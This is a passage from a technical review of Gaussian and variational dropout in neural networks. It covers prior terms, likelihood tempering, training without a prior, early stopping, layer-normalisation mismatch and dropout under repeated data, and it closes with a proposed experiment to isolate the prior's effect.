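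Gale and colleagues acknowledge that untried settings might have done better, but later practice seems to have followed their conclusion. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of pruned language models with one to two billion parameters, uses global magnitude pruning and a method called Wanda, at sparsity levels up to 60%. This is only one study, but its choice of methods is suggestive because it treats weight pruning as a standard way to reduce the cost of deploying language models. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the size of its input over a sample of data. The square of that score, θᵢ²(XᵀX)ᵢᵢ, equals the weight's term in dropout's noise penalty for linear regression, apart from the factor α. Wanda therefore prunes by a quantity close to dropout's penalty, but without the noise, the training or the prior.

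Recent work applies learned noise in settings with fewer noise levels. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) uses it for adapters, small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a large pretrained network. An adapter is a sum of simple components, and their number, the rank, is normally chosen by hand. The method learns one α per component instead of one per weight. Components whose α grows large drop out, so training selects the rank. The prior term plays the same role as in sparse variational dropout, but the method uses a tiny fraction of the memory.

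Other work learns α for its uncertainty and doesn't want any weights to disappear. In *BARNN*, Coscia and colleagues compute one α per layer from the earlier steps of the sequence that the network is modelling. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) uses input-dependent noise of this kind in flow matching, a way of training generative models. Its prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with a setting p between 0 and 1, and the prior term is

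(α + 1)(1 − p)/p + log( p/(1 − p) ) − log α − 1.

Up to a factor of two, this is the divergence from q to a Gaussian prior with variance θ²p/(1 − p). Like the terms that reproduce dropout, it contains no θ. It is smallest at α = p/(1 − p), the noise level of ordinary dropout at rate p, and grows without limit as α approaches zero or infinity. With p = 0.2, it pulls α towards 0.25. The log-uniform prior and the fitted Gaussian both favour ever more noise and so remove weights, whereas this prior keeps the noise near a chosen level while still allowing it to change with the data.

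## Experiments on generalisation with and without a prior term

At a fixed noise level, neither the log-uniform prior nor a Gaussian prior fitted to each weight changes how Gaussian dropout trains a network, so no experiment can show a difference between training with one of these priors and training without it. Experiments can still measure how much the noise alone improves generalisation, whether noise levels learned with a prior term work better than fixed ones, and how strong that term should be. Hardly anyone has set out to answer these questions, and most of the evidence comes from comparisons run for other purposes.

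### Fixed noise and no prior term

Srivastava and colleagues provided the first evidence in 2014, a year before anyone attached the log-uniform prior to dropout. Dropout lowered the error on MNIST, and Gaussian noise did at least as well as Bernoulli noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the plain network's MNIST error was the best earlier result rather than a matched control, and some of the lowest errors came from networks that also capped the size of their weights.

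A modern test on larger networks found that Gaussian noise had almost no effect on accuracy. *MAGDrop* (Safder and Kim, 2025) adds the noise to the weights of a classifier's last layer and sets its size with a rule based on recent gradients, without a variational objective. Safder and Kim trained two image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet-1K. A Vision Transformer reached an accuracy of 78.57% with the noise and 78.51% without it, and a convolutional network reached 82.14% with it and 82.23% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could easily be chance. The noise was also weak, with a default standard deviation of about 0.01 per weight, and the training recipe already included weight decay, heavy data augmentation and averaging of the weights over time.

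Safder and Kim use a prior to guarantee a bound on test error, not to train the network. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a noisy classifier on new data by its error on a sample plus an amount that grows with KL(q ‖ p)/n, where n is the size of the sample. They split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, centred the prior on weights trained on one half, and then trained the network and computed the bound on the other 25,000 images. With noise on all 6,000 weights of the last layer, the divergence was about 8,625 nats and the bound was 44%, although the error on the sample was only about 7%. Restricting the noise to 50 directions reduced the divergence to about 11 nats and the bound to 19%, while the accuracy of the noise-free network fell from 83.7% to 82.3%. A log-uniform prior could not provide such a guarantee, because its divergence contains an arbitrary constant.

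### Fixed and learned noise

Kingma and colleagues compared fixed noise with noise learned under a prior term. They trained networks of several sizes with Bernoulli dropout, Gaussian dropout using shared or independent noise at fixed levels, and variational dropout, which learns the noise level α for either kind of noise. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers, and their results are averages over five runs. The CIFAR-10 networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Learned noise had its largest advantage in small networks.

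The fixed rates were the usual recommendations for every network size, 0.5 for hidden layers and 0.2 for inputs. Srivastava and colleagues had developed those values on large networks. Variational dropout's advantage may therefore come partly from being the only method with a rate suited to each network. A search over fixed values of α on validation data might have produced the same gain without a prior.

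The best method in the comparison was the variant with learned shared noise and the prior term divided by three. Kingma and colleagues suggest that dividing the prior term prevents underfitting. They present these errors only in a graph and do not report how the result depends on the divisor.

Kharitonov and colleagues needed a much smaller factor, 0.05, on CIFAR-10, and they also introduced the prior term gradually over the first 20 epochs. Their MNIST network needed no such scaling. All of their networks learned α with some prior term, so their results do not show whether either of the two priors they compared was better than fixed noise.

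A rough calculation shows why a full-strength prior term makes a large network underfit. With no weights left, the loss on CIFAR-10 is 2.30 nats per image, as it was for random labels, or about 115,000 nats over the 50,000 training images. A perfect fit can reduce the loss by at most this amount. The prior term adds a penalty of 2.93 nats for each weight with α = 0.01, so a perfect fit improves the lower bound only if it needs fewer than about 39,000 such weights. Multiplying the prior term by 0.05 raises this limit to about 790,000.

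### What a weaker prior term means

Multiplying the prior term by a number κ below 1 gives the same optimum as multiplying the expected log-likelihood by 1/κ, so the training set counts as if it contained 1/κ copies of every example. This is called likelihood tempering. Dividing the prior term by three corresponds to three copies, and multiplying it by 0.05 corresponds to twenty.

A single weight measured 100 times shows the effect. The example uses the fitted Gaussian prior and an average measurement of 0.2. Under a flat prior, the true posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column gives the smallest average that keeps the weight from disappearing.

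| Factor κ | Learned α | Mean θ | Standard deviation of q | Smallest average that keeps the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.100 |
| 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

A smaller κ shrinks the weights less and keeps weights that inference with κ = 1 would remove. It also makes q far too narrow. With κ = 0.05, its standard deviation is less than a quarter of the true posterior's. As κ approaches zero, so does α, and training becomes ordinary maximum likelihood without noise.

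Experiments have repeatedly needed a small κ, which indicates that the value given by Bayes' rule makes the prior term too strong, at least for accuracy. The best value may still be above zero, because the term also keeps the learned noise from vanishing.

### Tempering in wide linear networks

The excessive strength could come from a poor prior, from the restricted form of q, or from the size of the network. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out the effect of size exactly for a simple case. Their network has d inputs, M hidden units without a nonlinearity, and one output:

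f(x) = Σₘ bₘ (aₘ·x).

All the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero. The variance is 1/d for input weights and 1/M for output weights, which keeps the typical size of the output the same at every width. As M grows, the exact posterior of this network approaches that of ordinary Bayesian linear regression. Variational inference with a q that treats the weights as independent behaves quite differently.

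Let w be the slope of the average prediction, so that w = Σₘ μ(bₘ)μ(aₘ), where μ denotes a mean under q. Giving the network a nonzero slope raises the prior term by

½ Σₘ ( d‖μ(aₘ)‖² + M μ(bₘ)² ) ≥ √(dM)·‖w‖.

The inequality holds because the average of two numbers is at least their geometric mean. With standardised inputs, n examples and label noise of variance σ², a slope w can raise the expected log-likelihood by at most (n/σ²)‖R‖‖w‖, where R is the least-squares slope. If √(dM) exceeds (n/σ²)‖R‖, any nonzero slope increases the penalty by more than it increases the expected log-likelihood, so the best slope is zero. With 40 examples, two inputs, σ² = 20 and ‖R‖ = 2, this happens once the network has more than eight hidden units. The average prediction is then zero for every input, whereas exact Bayesian inference would give half the least-squares slope.

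Multiplying the prior term by a factor T weakens the left side of this comparison, so T must fall as the network widens for the slope to be nonzero. In the same example with 1,000 hidden units, the slope stays at zero until T is below about 0.09. Zhang and Randrianarisoa found the limits for every T proportional to a power of M.

| How T falls as the width M grows | Average prediction | Variance of the prediction |
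|---|---|---|
| More slowly than 1/√M | Zero | Same as under the prior |
| As 1/√M, with a small enough constant | Between zero and least squares | Same as under the prior |
| Between 1/√M and 1/M | Least squares | Same as under the prior |
| As 1/M | Least squares | Below that of the prior |
| Faster than 1/M | Least squares | Zero |

The mean and variance respond at different rates, so no T of this form gets both right. Numerical experiments with 40 examples and widths of up to 2²⁸ hidden units confirmed this. At the test input, exact inference gives a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. A factor proportional to 1/√M, with the right constant, reproduced the mean but left the variance at the prior value of 0.5. A factor proportional to 1/M reproduced the variance but gave a mean of 2.05, the least-squares value. Earlier recommendations to scale the prior term by 1/M therefore recover at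 best only the variance in this model.

The theorem suggests that a factor such as 1/3 or 0.05 may not give good uncertainty estimates even if it gives good accuracy. Kingma and colleagues and Kharitonov and colleagues judged their factors by classification error, which depends mainly on the average prediction. The theorem does not cover their networks, because it assumes a fixed Gaussian prior, no nonlinearity, a fixed amount of data and a perfect optimiser. Zhang and Randrianarisoa also mention successful applications of Gaussian variational learning to large modern networks, so the problem does not make such methods useless at scale.

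### A distribution over weights trained on the expected loss

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (Wenger, Coker and colleagues, 2025) removes the prior term instead of weakening it. It trains a Gaussian distribution over weights, including its variance, on the expected loss alone. This is the most direct test of learned noise without a prior term. The method ought to fail, because a single best setting of the weights fits at least as well as any spread around it.

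The argument is correct but incomplete. In an overparameterised model, one with more weights than training examples, a single point is only one of many distributions that reach the lowest loss. Suppose that a linear model has two weights and one training example, with inputs (1, 1) and label 1. The expected squared error is

(1 − μ₁ − μ₂)² + Var(w₁ + w₂).

It is zero whenever the means add up to 1 and the sum of the weights has no variance. The difference w₁ − w₂ can vary freely, because the example does not constrain it.

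Training reaches one of these distributions, depending on its initialisation. Wenger and colleagues write the covariance as SSᵀ and train the matrix S by gradient descent. If both weights start as independent N(0, 1) variables, each gradient step changes only the part of S that affects the sum. After training, both weights have mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, and their correlation is −1. The prediction for the training input (1, 1) is then exactly 1. The data do not determine the prediction for the input (1, −1), which keeps its initial mean of 0 and variance of 2.

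Wenger and colleagues prove this pattern for linear regression with any number of inputs. If gradient descent converges to a minimum of the expected loss, it reaches the minimising distribution closest to the starting distribution in 2-Wasserstein distance. The square of this distance is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussians with independent weights, it is the sum of the squared differences in means and in standard deviations. In the example, moving both means from 0 to 0.5 contributes 0.5, and removing the unit standard deviation of the noise along (1, 1) contributes 1, for a total of 1.5. The KL divergence is infinite here because q has no variance in one direction. The theorem also holds for minibatch training and training with momentum.

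A second theorem covers classification when a linear model can separate the two classes. Under an exponential loss, the means grow without limit in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and the variance of the predictions on the training examples shrinks to zero. In directions that the training inputs do not span, the model keeps its starting distribution. The theorem assumes that the examples closest to the boundary span the same space as the whole training set. Wenger and colleagues expect a similar result for cross-entropy but don't prove one.

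For linear regression, a single training run with this method gives the same distribution as an infinitely large ensemble. In the example, if one trains many models separately, drawing each starting weight from N(0, 1), every model moves to the nearest pair of weights that adds up to 1. The weights of these models have the same means, variances and correlation as the trained distribution.

Wenger and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training, deep ensembles, weight-space variational inference (which keeps the KL term) and several methods that add uncertainty to a network during or after ordinary training. The data sets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the networks were LeNet-5 or ResNet-34. They trained every model for 200 epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds. Only the input and output layers had random weights, which added as little as 10%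 to the memory use of ordinary training.

On ordinary test images, the method had about the same error as most of the alternatives, and only the ensembles were more accurate. Its predicted probabilities were consistently among the best calibrated. Its log-likelihood was substantially better than the ordinary network's, whereas that of weight-space variational inference was occasionally worse. Wenger and colleagues also tested images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at maximum severity. Ensembles again had the lowest error, followed by the method, which gave better uncertainty estimates than the ensembles on all the corrupted data sets.

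These results show that learned weight noise can be useful with no prior term in the objective, but they are only weak evidence about dropout, because the noise has a different form. In the example, the two weights can keep their variance because they can be perfectly negatively correlated. Gaussian dropout draws separate noise for each input, so the variance of w₁ + w₂ is α₁θ₁² + α₂θ₂², which is zero only if each weight is zero or has no noise. If training could choose α₁ and α₂ without a prior term, it would remove all the noise. Variational dropout with learned α therefore needs its prior term.

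Without a prior term, the starting distribution acts as the prior, so a different starting distribution gives a different result. If both weights start with variance 4 instead of 1, the prediction for (1, −1) keeps a variance of 8 instead of 2. Gradient descent does not treat this implicit prior quite as Bayes' rule would. Suppose that w₁ starts with variance 1 and w₂ with variance 4. Bayes' rule, applied to an error-free label, changes the more uncertain weight more and gives means of 0.2 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.8 for each weight. Gradient descent gives both weights a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25.

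For every data set except MNIST, the networks started from pretrained weights in all but the input and output layers. Pretrained weights contain much more information than the usual zero-mean prior. The scale of the initial weights and the learning rate of each layer also matter. Wenger and colleagues adapted a scheme for choosing both so that a learning rate tuned on a small network also works for a large one. The method often needed a lower learning rate than ordinary training, and sometimes slightly more epochs.

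### Other regularisers in the same experiments

Most of these experiments combine the noise with something else that restrains the weights. Kingma and colleagues, for example, used early stopping with all their methods, which means that they chose the number of epochs by the error on validation data. Early stopping acts much like a Gaussian prior. Suppose that gradient descent starts from zero and fits two weights whose inputs are uncorrelated, with sums of squares of 100 and 1, and that both least-squares weights are 1. With a learning rate η, a weight whose input has sum of squares S reaches

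1 − (1 − ηS)ᵗ

after t steps. At η = 0.005 and t = 200, the weights are 1.00 and 0.63. Ridge regression with λ = 0.58 gives 0.99 and 0.63. A network trained with noise, early stopping and no explicit penalty can therefore still behave as if it had a prior.

Early stopping can also hide the benefit of the noise. If training of the network without dropout stops just before it begins to overfit, the noise has less overfitting to prevent. A fair comparison would report the error both at the best epoch and after long training, since the first measures performance with early stopping and the second measures performance without it.

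A similar problem arises in the MNIST networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained with a cap on the weights, and in the CIFAR-10 network that Molchanov and colleagues pretrained with weight decay, because both methods limit the weights.

The way people evaluate networks can bias the comparison against those trained with noise. Many networks apply layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a list of activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the activations have mean zero, dropout noise multiplies their variance by 1 + α. The normalisation then divides by a larger standard deviation, so during training its outputs are on average 1/√(1 + α) times as large as they would be without noise. At test time there is no noise, so the outputs are larger than those the weights were trained on. Ellmen, Errington and colleagues (2026) derived this factor for Bernoulli noise in *Correcting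 the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models*. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so it also applies to Gaussian dropout.

At a dropout rate of 0.1 the factor is 0.95, and one protein model moved parts of its predicted structures about 5.6% too far in its first step. Correcting the factor after training improved accuracy by 0.3% to 13% in all ten models Ellmen and colleagues tested. In the model they studied most closely, averaging many noisy predictions gave about the same gain. At α = 1 the factor would be 0.71, a much larger mismatch. When an experiment trains with noise and tests without it, an error in the evaluation may thus be mistaken for an effect of the noise. The networks of Srivastava and colleagues predate layer normalisation, so their results don't have this problem.

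### When dropout still helps large models

Whether dropout noise helps large models now depends mainly on how often training repeats the same data. Liu and colleagues found that their language models did better without dropout when trained on their data only once. They also tried *early dropout*, which applies the noise for the first part of training and then switches it off. Models with noise in the first 35% of training were still worse than those without any dropout. Practice had already moved away from dropout. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, from 2019 and 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas the 2023 report on LLaMA does not mention dropout.

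High-quality text is limited, and developers have begun to repeat it in training. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a fixed total number of tokens (pieces of text) and varied how many of them were unique. The models had 80 million, 200 million or 1 billion active parameters. Some were dense, using every parameter for every token, and others were mixtures of experts, which route each token to a few of many subnetworks. The total for the 80-million-parameter models was 1.6 billion tokens, so repeating the data 64 times leaves 25 million unique tokens.

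Dense models began to lose accuracy at about eight repetitions and mixtures of experts at about four. Jha and colleagues then tried Bernoulli dropout at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. High rates hurt performance when the data were mostly unique, but they greatly reduced the damage from many repetitions. Without dropout, mixtures of experts fell behind dense models at 32 repetitions, but with enough dropout they outperformed them even at 64. No method matched training on entirely unique data. Dropout also reduced the loss from deleting any single expert, which suggests that the models relied less on individual experts.

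The same study compared noise with a prior. Jha and colleagues varied the weight decay coefficient from 0.05 to 0.4, and the differences in performance were within the experiment's random variation. This is some of the best current evidence that noise can prevent overfitting where a Gaussian prior on the weights doesn't, but every model had some weight decay, and the coefficients covered only a factor of eight. Weight decay might have helped more at higher values. Jha and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lovelace and colleagues in which a tenfold increase in weight decay reduced the estimated harm from repetition by about 70%, though it made training on unique data worse.

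The form and place of the noise also matter. Zeroing a whole subnetwork's output for randomly chosen tokens worked about as well as dropout at high repetition and did less harm at low repetition. Multiplying the router's input by uniform random numbers had no clear effect, but this noise was much weaker than dropout and affected only the choice of experts. At the strongest setting, the numbers lay between 0.6 and 1.4 and had a variance of about 0.05, whereas a dropout rate of 0.4 corresponds to α = 0.67.

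Noise in the training data can serve the same purpose as noise in the activations. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters for at least 100 epochs on only 75 million tokens. Without added noise, the loss on held-out text reached its minimum of 4.015 after 16 epochs and then rose. Replacing a random 15% of the input tokens with other tokens lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to epoch 28. Masking 15% of the tokens gave a minimum of 3.910, and combining weaker random replacement with two other changes to the prediction task gave 3.805.

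The comparison uses the lowest loss of each run, which is what perfect early stopping would achieve, so the gain of 0.174 from random replacement comes on top of early stopping. All runs used a weight decay of 0.033. The experiment therefore shows that input noise helps when combined with a weak Gaussian prior, but not what it would do without that prior. Chen and colleagues did not compare input noise with dropout.

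Smaller scientific models still use dropout routinely. According to Ellmen and colleagues, many variants of the AlphaFold2 design for predicting protein structures include it. ImmuneBuilder, which predicts antibody structures, is trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and then fine-tuned without it, the reverse of the usual practice in language models.

### An experiment that would isolate the prior

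No experiment described above separates the effect of the noise from that of every form of prior. One that did would compare six versions of the same architecture, trained from the same distribution of starting weights. Every version with noise would use independent Gaussian noise.

| Version | Noise | Penalty or prior term |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | None |
| Decay | None | Weight decay, tuned |
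| Noise | Fixed α, tuned | None |
| Noise with decay | Fixed α, tuned | Weight decay, tuned |
| Learned noise | α learned | Log-uniform or fitted Gaussian prior, full strength |
| Frozen noise | The α values that the learned-noise version found | None |

Comparing the network trained with noise to the plain network measures the effect of noise alone. Adding weight decay to the noise shows whether a proper Gaussian prior improves a network that already has well-chosen noise. The network with learned noise should be compared with the one with tuned noise, because beating an untuned dropout rate of 0.5 would show only that 0.5 was a bad choice.

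The frozen-noise version tests how the prior term acts when α is learned. For given α values, the gradient of the objective with respect to θ is the same with and without the prior term, so the frozen-noise version could also converge to any weights that the learned-noise version could converge to. If the two versions reach the same error, the prior term has contributed only a good choice of α. If the learned-noise version does better, the gradual change in α during training must have helped the optimiser find better weights.

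Each version should have the same tuning budget and no cap on the weights. Training should continue well past the point where the plain network overfits, with results reported for both the best epoch and the last. The networks should be tested both without noise and by averaging predictions over many noisy passes, and scored on log-likelihood and calibration as well as error. The experiment should also cover several amounts of training data, because the noise penalty grows with the amount of data while weight decay does not.

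The number of runs matters too, because the differences are small. On CIFAR-10, the two priors that Kharitonov and colleagues compared differed by 0.33 percentage points, with standard deviations of about 0.28 over five seeds. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 11 seeds per version. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points, about the gap between Gaussian and Bernoulli noise in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, would take about 120.
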